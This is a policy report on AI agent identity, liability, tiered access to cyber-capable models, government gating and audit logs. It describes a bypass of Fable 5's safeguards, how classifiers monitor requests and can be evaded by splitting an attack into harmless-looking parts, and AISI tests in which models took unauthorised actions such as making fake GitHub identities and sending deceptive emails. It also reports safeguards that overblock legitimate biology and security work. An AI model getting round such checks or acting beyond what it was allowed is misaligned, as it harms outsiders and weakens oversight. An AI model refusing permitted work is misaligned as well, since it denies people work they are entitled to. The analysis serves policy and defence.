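All of this depends on someone issuing the tokens. A company that runs agents on its own servers can issue them through its staff login system. NIST also suggests confining agents on employees' computers to a sandbox, a closed environment where they can reach only what they need. This would help the security firm, which wants to know what its agents do. But someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital has good reason to leave the identifier out, and nobody can force the model to add one.

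The services that agents use have more power to require IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service for financial transactions could limit how many requests it accepts from agents without IDs. They recommend only limited experiments and would still let unidentified agents in, since many are harmless. A stricter bank could refuse them entirely. But an agent with its user's password can pose as the user, and NIST acknowledges that companies may struggle to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is in the early stages of exploring separate credentials for agents that would stay linked to their users.

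Delegation tokens are most useful for tracing people who have accepted the rules, including honest users whose agents go wrong. Even perfect checks of these tokens would not help a hospital whose attacker breaks in through a software flaw, because the attacker never asks for permission. Investigators then have to rely on other evidence, such as payments for rented computers.

### Chains across several companies

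Suppose T-07 sends a suspicious file to another company's agent for analysis, and that agent queries a third company's database. No company sees the whole chain. Potaroo's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a draft for "Transaction Tokens", which carry the user's identity from one program to the next, but only within a trusted domain, such as one company's systems.

The database company must first decide whether to trust a signature from a security firm it has never dealt with. Software can fetch the public key used to check the firm's signatures, but according to Reece, no technique can remove the need for an initial step that ties the key to the real firm. Somebody has to check the firm, and this check has the same weaknesses as other company checks. After that, the firm can sign each new key with the old one, so the database company doesn't have to repeat the process.

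Revoking permissions is also harder across companies. If the database company contacts the security firm before every action, it depends on the firm's servers and lets the firm see where its agents are working. If it relies on a saved list, it may accept a permission that Ruiz has already cancelled. Reece wants each company to set a maximum age for its list and refuse requests once the list is older than that. An hour might be acceptable for a database query but probably not for a payment.

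After an incident, the investigator has to combine records from all three companies. If each request carries the whole signed chain, the database company can show who authorised the query even if the analysis company refuses to help. The investigator would still not know what happened inside the analysis company, so contracts between the companies should probably require each to keep its records and hand them over.

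### Who is responsible when an agent departs from its instructions?

Tracing an action to Ruiz does not make her responsible for it. South and colleagues turn to the law of agency, which governs when a person or firm (the principal) is legally responsible for the acts of somebody acting on its behalf. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the principal may be liable even for acts it never authorised, if an outsider could reasonably believe that it had. It is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents. A delegation token could help an outsider who checked it, because it is good evidence that the agent had permission. It could also help the principal, because an outsider who ignored a limit written in the token can less easily claim to have been misled.

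Companies are unlikely to escape liability by blaming their software. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's systems and held the airline responsible. The case concerned a company's own chatbot, so it doesn't settle how a deployer and a provider should share a loss.

Suppose Ruiz told C-41 to scan gently, but T-07 ran an aggressive scan and crashed the hospital's portal. Ruiz chose the task, but her instruction was sensible and she could not inspect the model. Holding her liable would also encourage firms to collect employees' approvals mainly to shift blame. She should answer for her own conduct, for example if she knowingly authorised an attack or lent somebody her login.

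The firm, as deployer, has a stronger responsibility because it chose the agent, decided what the agent could access, and could have set a scanning speed limit that no instruction could override. The hospital also has a contract with the firm and may not know which model the firm uses. The argument for holding the provider responsible is that only it can correct the model, and it may see the same failure across many customers. But if the provider paid for every failure, deployers would have less reason to restrict their agents.

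The best default is probably for the deployer to compensate outsiders, then recover the cost from the provider if the model failed in a use the provider had said it could handle. But under some contracts, such as OpenAI's cyber terms, the deployer may have to bear the loss even when the model caused it. The deployer may also need the provider's records to prove that the model failed.

Private users need a different rule. A person who uses a shopping agent at home is not a deployer under the EU AI Act, and has no security team to set the agent's limits. If the agent ignores a clear spending limit, the provider is better able to prevent the error and spread its cost. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, can already release a person from a mistake made when dealing with an automated system if the system offered no reasonable way to correct it. But the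 Act covers the person's own error, so it may not help someone whose agent made the mistake.

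## How would access to capabilities be tiered by risk?

Tiered access keeps some of a model's abilities away from people the provider has not vetted. It can prevent harm, whereas tracing an action to a person mostly helps after something has gone wrong. The provider has to grade capabilities and users separately. A capability's grade depends on how much harm it could do in the wrong hands and how easily an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. A user's grade depends on how sure the provider is of who the user is, what the user's work involves and how well the user protects the account.

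### Matching the capability to the user

Suppose capabilities and account clearances are both graded from 1 to 4. If a request calls for a capability of grade c and the account has clearance u, a simple gate lets the model answer when c ≤ u. Dana Ruiz, the analyst at the security firm, might ask what a software patch fixes (c = 1) and then ask for an exploit (c = 3), a program that uses a flaw to break in. If her firm has clearance 3, the model answers both requests. Someone with an ordinary account gets only the explanation of the patch.

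Operators have to guess c, because a request rarely shows what the answer is for. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". That person may want to fix them or to break into someone else's system.

Neither grade shows whether the target's owner has agreed. The hospital agreed to tests of servers A and B, so the same exploit aimed at server C would be an attack, even though Ruiz has the clearance. Delegation tokens could help because they name the permitted servers, so the gate could refuse any other target. For now, providers mostly rely on promises. OpenAI limits customers to systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires companies' in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test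 in advance.

### A four-tier scheme for cyber capability

The illustrative table below borrows from OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes but matches neither. A penetration test is an authorised attack to find weaknesses.

| Tier | What the provider releases | Identity check | Permitted uses | Logging | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General | Explaining code, reviewing it for mistakes, fixing known flaws | Working email address and payment method | Any lawful use | Requests and answers for 30 days, with automatic misuse flags | Repeated attempts to get forbidden help |
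| 2. Defensive | Analysing malware, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Government ID or company registration; phishing-resistant login | Protecting systems that the user owns or may test | As tier 1, plus human review of flags | As tier 1, plus a false application or a shared login |
| 3. Offensive testing | Writing exploits, running penetration tests | Firms only; proof of past testing work; named staff with hardware keys | Tests that the system's owner has approved in writing | As tier 2, plus every tool call, its target and the owner's approval, for a year | As tier 2, plus any test outside the approved targets |
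| 4. Critical systems | Long autonomous attacks on very well-protected systems, such as power grids | As tier 3, plus an in-person check of each user and a review of who owns the firm | One approved project in a closed environment | As tier 3, plus live monitoring and a copy outside the firm | As tier 3; access also ends with the project |

Tiers 2 and 3 are the hardest to separate, because the surest way to confirm that a flaw is real is to exploit it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) separates them partly by what is being targeted. In its examples, a vetted defender could get a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, but only the more restricted model would run it against a live server.

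Some uses should remain forbidden at every tier. Anthropic's list includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and election interference.

The table lists narrower grounds for withdrawing access than current contracts do. OpenAI, for example, may suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. Broad powers let a provider act within minutes on a suspicion, which matters during an attack. But a firm that loses access halfway through a hospital's test should at least be told which rule it broke. A reasonable compromise would be to allow quick suspensions on suspicion but permanent withdrawal only on a listed ground.

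### Placing a capability in a tier

Providers begin by grading whole models. They run dangerous-capability tests, which measure how well a model performs harmful tasks in a controlled setting, and compare the results with thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

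According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra, the first model to meet this threshold, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating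 system. OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that Astra was Critical.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, and a failed test is weak evidence about what a patient attacker could get from a model. If a model fails all 20 tasks in such a test, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). A 14% success rate might be enough for an attacker with many possible targets. The model may also have failed because the testers gave it too little time. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol beat a specialised cyber model on ExploitBench when each had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600 turns.

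When the result is uncertain, the cautious course is to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and keep testing. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. After early results suggested that the model might be Critical, the company delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks while it gathered evidence and strengthened the safeguards. It confirmed the rating on 1 September 2026 and released the model two days later. The case for caution is that a delay, unlike an attack, can be reversed. But a delay also leaves defenders without the tool, so a provisional rating should probably come with a deadline and a list of the tests that would settle it. Otherwise, a company could hold a model back indefinitely over a vague worry.

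A model's rating measures what it can do, but the danger to outsiders also depends on what its safeguards let through, so the rating alone does not determine who may use it. Astra is rated Critical, yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. Its safeguards block advanced cyber work for ordinary users. GPT-5.6-Cyber is rated only High, but it is limited to vetted users because OpenAI trained it to help with that work.

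The provider has to grade the tasks within each model by risk, and it can change these grades over time. Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked requests to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, its successor, Fable 5.1, is allowed to find them for any user but still not to develop exploits. One good reason to lower a task's tier is that other widely available tools can already do it, because restricting the task then inconveniences defenders and does little to hinder attackers.

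Risk ratings from different companies are not comparable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, but still placed it in the lower risk category under its own framework. A law that restricted "critical" models would therefore need to define that term itself. Otherwise, whether the law applied could depend on the scale a company chose.

### How providers build the gates

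**Separate model versions.** A provider can train a second version of a model to refuse less and offer it only to approved accounts. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's figures suggest why a separate version may be necessary. The company measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Vetted users on the programme's lower tier get the same model without the outside filters, and that version completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters did little for penetration testers making these requests because nearly all the resistance came from the model's own training. The test covered only advanced requests, and the filters may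 well matter more for routine defensive work.

**Classifiers** are smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers and step in when they detect a forbidden subject. They let a provider sell one model in two forms. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its classifiers flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was notified. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards lifted. Cyber defenders could get the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic planned to lift only the biology and chemistry safeguards for biomedical researchers.

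Classifiers are easier to adjust than the model itself because they are smaller and can be retrained separately. But the dangerous abilities remain in a model that everyone can use, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyber tasks, although those tests did not include attempts to evade them. A classifier that sees one request at a time can also miss an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests. This is partly why Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days by default.

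**Per-account permissions.** The provider's software looks up the account's clearance and chooses the model version and classifier settings to match. At a large customer, the clearance should cover only the people who need it. Anthropic has companies assign it to particular staff roles or to a separate workspace, and on its developer platform every workspace loses access if the company exceeds its user limit. Providers can also give an account less than ordinary clearance. OpenAI, for example, makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

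A provider can also withhold direct use of the model and release only its results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that runs Mythos 5 over a customer's code, looks for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. A small company can use it to fix its software even if no one on its staff is cleared to ask the model for an exploit.

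### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, while organisations that needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only scheme. In April the company added further tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could, for example, analyse compiled software without its source code. It aimed to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

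Since August the programme has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives access to the specialised cyber models. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. Daybreak Blue members were due to get that access later.

The eligibility rules leave OpenAI considerable discretion. Approval to use the specialised model is not automatic, even for customers who buy a contract. The company considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor concerns the applicant's usefulness more than its safety, and it probably favours large firms.

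Ruiz's firm could use the programme to test the hospital's servers with the hospital's permission. OpenAI has also relaxed its ban on resale for some companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), firms such as IBM and Cisco may build the models into security products and services for their customers.

### Anthropic's restricted releases

In April 2026, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. The project started with about 50 organisations and later added around 150, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026). When it announced the expansion, Anthropic said it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other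 developer did either. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 with new safeguards, which it judged strong enough to offer the model to everyone.

The company has kept this arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos and Fable models are again the same underlying model, and only vetted organisations can use the Mythos version for cyber defence or life sciences. Since October, security professionals have applied for one of three tiers:

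| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration tests, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

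For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without this must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work, such as a client's reference. These rules make it harder for front companies to qualify, but they also delay honest new firms. Anthropic also requires background checks and company-controlled devices, but it accepts the applicant's own attestation for both.

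Red Team Access would still not let Ruiz test the hospital's systems, because Anthropic's tiers cover only a company's own systems and work for clients needs separate approval. The firm would have to register a managed service, in which its staff run the model and the hospital receives only finished reports.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including that its main business is not cyber defence, that someone could divert the capabilities or legally compel access to them, and that its customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the top tier, and it moved existing Glasswing members to that tier without a new review for current models.

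### How much legitimate work the gates block

Both companies admit that their gates block honest users, partly on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In late June it closed a loophole by adding a classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

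At launch, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. At 5%, someone with 20 sessions a week would see about one intervention a week. The rate probably varies widely between users: a novelist may never see an intervention, while a security researcher or biologist may see them many times a day. The figure also includes both correct and mistaken interventions.

Biology provides clearer evidence of overblocking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including ordinary questions about symptoms and lab results. In Anthropic's tests, an August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. If that figure covers all such switches, most of the original ones involved requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. The company later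 described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction for benign questions about elementary biology and medicine, so it is unclear how much professional research the update unblocked.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives with Fable 5.1 and, elsewhere in the same announcement, about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because an intervention can be correct. Some of the improvement came from changing the rules to allow vulnerability searches rather than from better detection.

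Vetted specialists can still face refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for approved specialists, completed only 57.3% of advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and researchers had complained of persistent refusals. Axios also reported high refusal rates among cyber defenders across several companies' models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also stop work unrelated to security and long-running agent tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

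All the percentages here come from the companies that run the gates, and none measures the share of legitimate requests that are wrongly blocked, which is the figure that matters most to honest users. Measuring it would require independent experts to judge which requests in a sample of real ones were legitimate. The companies could publish this figure for each tier without revealing how to evade the classifiers.

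### Tiers by use in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also has tiers, but mostly sorts systems by purpose. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, places heavy duties on high-risk uses, requires disclosure that some other systems are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone.

A loan officer at the bank uses the credit-scoring system, which might be a simple statistical model that can't hack anything. A capability scheme would put it in tier 1, open to anyone with an email address. Under the Act it is high-risk, so the software company and the bank will both have duties once the postponed rules apply, but neither has to vet the officer as a possible attacker.

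The other employee tests the bank's payment systems for weaknesses. For this work, the bank might apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. It would have to provide evidence of its security programme, name the team's leader, prove the testers' skills, and attest to background checks. The Act's high-risk rules do not require any of this vetting.

Neither approach can replace the other. Testing the system and examining its records might reveal that scores are systematically lower for one ethnic group, but a background check on the loan officer would not. A thorough assessment of the flaw-finding model before its release would not stop an employee with a grudge from using it against the bank.

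The tiers also change through different processes. Anthropic opened vulnerability searches to every Fable user by changing its own safeguards, but removing credit scoring from the Act's high-risk list would require a formal amendment. An amendment is slow, but it gives the bank time to prepare and people who depend on its loans a chance to object.

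## Who decides who gets access, and what can gating not prevent?

At present, providers usually write the access rules, judge the applications and hear complaints about their own decisions. In June 2026 the US government took over part of that role for about two weeks, a rare chance to see what changes when someone else decides.

### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It defines "covered frontier models" as those whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with it to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary,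 and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted cyber defenders. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. But on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, and the letter included a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

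Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the licence requirement. A 2018 statute lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get an item. The department was stretching both. Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under them. The requirement also applied to foreigners from every country, although the stated concern was about only a few.

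A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, triggered the export controls. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says its later tests showed that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But this is the company's account of its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

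Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A provider that had verified all its users' identities could have blocked only those the directive covered. But universal ID checks would make it easier to exclude people by nationality, which is a poor guide to risk. The directive barred a Canadian defending a hospital, while its terms left an American criminal free to use Fable 5.

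More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 23 June a customer, the legal-technology company Legion, sued. Three days later Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to receive Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power. Legion then dropped its suit, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane, so the case did not settle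 whether the directive was lawful.

OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's objection that this kind of process "keeps the best tools" from cyber defenders and others. The administration lifted the limits in July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model.

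### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Who gains power | Who can challenge a refusal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider alone | The company that sells the model | The applicant, but only by asking the company again | The company judges its own decisions |
| A licensing authority | A public agency, within limits set by statute | The applicant or provider, through the agency and then the courts | Slow, and easiest for large firms to afford |
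| A government with early access | The executive, especially its security agencies | The 2026 order gives nobody a right to sue, though other laws may | Secret criteria and informal pressure |
| An independent body that hears appeals | Its members and whoever appoints them | Any refused applicant | Adds delay and needs confidential evidence |

A provider knows its own model best and can act fastest, but it also has commercial reasons to favour large customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, criticises tiered access mainly for a lack of accountability. Its concerns are who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and how people denied access can challenge the decision. Anthropic's published criteria address some of these concerns, but not how to challenge a decision.

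A licensing authority could be required to publish its criteria and give reasons that a court can review. In the United States, this would take a statute. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a new law or an existing power to rely on. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. The main worry about licensing is that an administration that stands between a company and its revenue can extract concessions, as the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out, and later demands may have little to do with safety. A statute can narrow the grounds for refusal, but officials could still threaten delay.

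Early access lets officials test a model before anyone can misuse it and compare the results with intelligence that a company never sees. It also gives them more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. Anthropic relies on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so open conflict with the administration would have been expensive. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting framework voluntary "in name only". The administration completed the framework in August but still hadn't published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Without knowing the threshold, a company can't easily argue that its model falls below it.

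The EU shows that a government can have access to models on more open terms. RUSI points out that published articles of the EU AI Act allow the AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. These powers cover only the inspection of models, however, and do not help a security firm that a provider turns away.

None of these arrangements includes an independent appeal body, so how one should work is open to debate. It would need to see confidential evidence from both sides, decide within days, and have the power to overrule the provider. A provider could fairly ask who would be liable if the body granted access to an attacker, and the law would probably have to protect companies that follow the body's orders.

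The most defensible arrangement would probably have the provider decide first, under published criteria, and the independent body hear appeals. A statute would also let the government suspend a model for a short fixed period, after which it would have to justify the suspension to that body. In June, this would have required the Commerce Department to show its evidence to someone other than Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

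Whoever decides on access also needs a way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate each bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still takes, and how easily others could discover the technique. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. The scale could make decisions more consistent, although the companies writing it have an interest in lenient scores.

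### Models that anyone can download

The main objection to gating is that attackers can use a different model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers it learned in training. No provider sees the requests or can cut off a user, and users can remove the safeguards. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. If an open-weight model were as capable as Mythos, restricting access to Mythos would mostly inconvenience honest users.

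So far, open-weight models are somewhat behind closed ones. In October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI's analysis, which included the older GLM-5.2, put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May.

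Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public questions.

American rules do little about this route. The August framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Even if the framework covered them, the United States could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. On current evidence, restricting access to the best cyber model delays attackers by roughly half a year.

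### Why defenders might go first

Half a year may be enough to matter, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws that attackers would later find. When the maintainers of a widely used browser fix a vulnerability, everyone who installs the update is protected, including people who have never heard of the model. An attacker who finds the vulnerability first can exploit it until somebody notices. Who gets the model first therefore affects how much damage it does, even if both sides eventually have it.

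The benefit depends on how fast people install the fixes. Suppose defenders take one month to find a flaw and two months to write and test the fix, and a hospital takes another two months to install it. The hospital is safe after five months, just before a comparable open-weight model appears. If installation takes five months instead, the hospital is exposed for a month or two. These numbers are invented, but slow installation is a real problem for hospitals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one critic's point that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can.

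Fixes can also help attackers, since a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If early access produces many fixes, software makers need to get them to users very soon after publishing them. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, which could help.

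Openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach by OpenAI's models. A defender with a downloaded model doesn't need anyone's approval and can't lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. This is a good reason to admit many defenders early, but a weaker reason to publish the most dangerous models immediately, because attackers would get them on the same day.

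### Vetted insiders and divided tasks

Some misuse comes from people who have passed every check. If one of Dana Ruiz's colleagues at the security firm decides to attack a former employer, that person has a genuine passport, a hardware key and a job that explains the requests. Vetting reduces the number of such people but doesn't eliminate them. If 200 organisations each have 75 cleared users and one user in 10,000 is malicious, the expected number of malicious users is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is about 78%.

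Firms can limit what an insider can do alone, for example by requiring a second person to approve each target and by removing access on the day someone leaves. These measures work best when the model runs inside a system that only allows approved targets. They are much less effective if the insider can copy an exploit and use it outside that system.

Trustworthy users can also get unsafe results. AISI is about as trustworthy as users get, yet during its cyber tests in July, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nolan reports that these included fake GitHub identities and deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Better vetting of users would not have helped, because the institute's staff meant no harm.

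Attackers without special clearance can divide harmful work into harmless-looking parts. A request to explain an error message or tidy up some code gives a provider little reason to refuse, and the purpose may become clear only when somebody combines the answers. RUSI cites a case from late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group used a commercially available model with its own scaffolding, the software that gives a model tasks and connects it to tools. Ordinary access was evidently enough for a capable group to do much of its work.

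A provider is more likely to detect an attacker if it looks at an account's whole history. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each suspicious request is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Twenty such requests, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, and raise the probability of an attack to around 25%. After only five, the probability would still be below one in a thousand. It therefore helps if a provider can link accounts that belong to the same person, but no provider sees what that person asks a competitor's model or a downloaded one.

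The method is weakest for vetted testers. Their ordinary work consists of requests that would look suspicious from anyone else, so the ratio for each request may be close to 1, and the provider learns little even from a long history. It has to rely instead on checking the target and its owner's consent.

### Who gets shut out

Gating favours organisations that already have certificates, well-known clients and staff to fill in forms. Secrecy adds to their advantage. Only a handful of companies attended when officials presented the August framework, according to Nolan's source. Smaller laboratories fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

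Independent researchers may need deeper access than ordinary customers to find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but the company that decides whether to grant it may not welcome the results. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks providers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. A provider can claim to comply while giving evaluators too little access to do their work.

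People outside the United States have the least secure access. The June directive cut off allies as well as adversaries, and the organisations that first got Mythos 5 back were American. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and towards national projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Switching may be sensible for a hospital in a poorer country, which runs much of the same software as an American hospital and has less money to recover from an attack. But American restrictions may also drive users to models that no American provider controls.

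Providers and governments could easily publish their criteria, set deadlines for decisions and give reasons for refusals. RUSI calls for shared benchmarks and processes across the industry, which could also spare small firms from proving themselves separately to every provider. A trusted body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, could vouch for organisations that can't meet the tests, or run the model on their behalf and pass on the fixes. Independent researchers could apply through a university or a recognised evaluator, as long as the company whose model they test does not choose them.

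Executive Order 14409 tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it creates no enforceable right to that help, and it does nothing for similar organisations abroad. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for legislation, because a new administration can undo executive measures as easily as its predecessor made them. A statute could reserve early-access places for small defenders and give refused applicants a right of appeal. Foreign applicants would still depend on American lawmakers who don't answer to them, unless their own governments negotiated access.

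## What must an audit log record, and for how long?

People need audit logs to find out later what an AI system did. EU law will require automatic logs for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, but it lets the companies that build and use those systems decide most of what the logs contain.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act begins by requiring that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. A company that makes loan-scoring software for a bank must therefore build logging into the product, because notes written by loan officers at the end of the day would not be enough.

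The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may have changed substantially or may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights; helping the provider monitor it after sale; and helping the deployer monitor it in daily use. If a credit bureau changed its data format and thousands of scores dropped overnight, that event would probably matter for all three.

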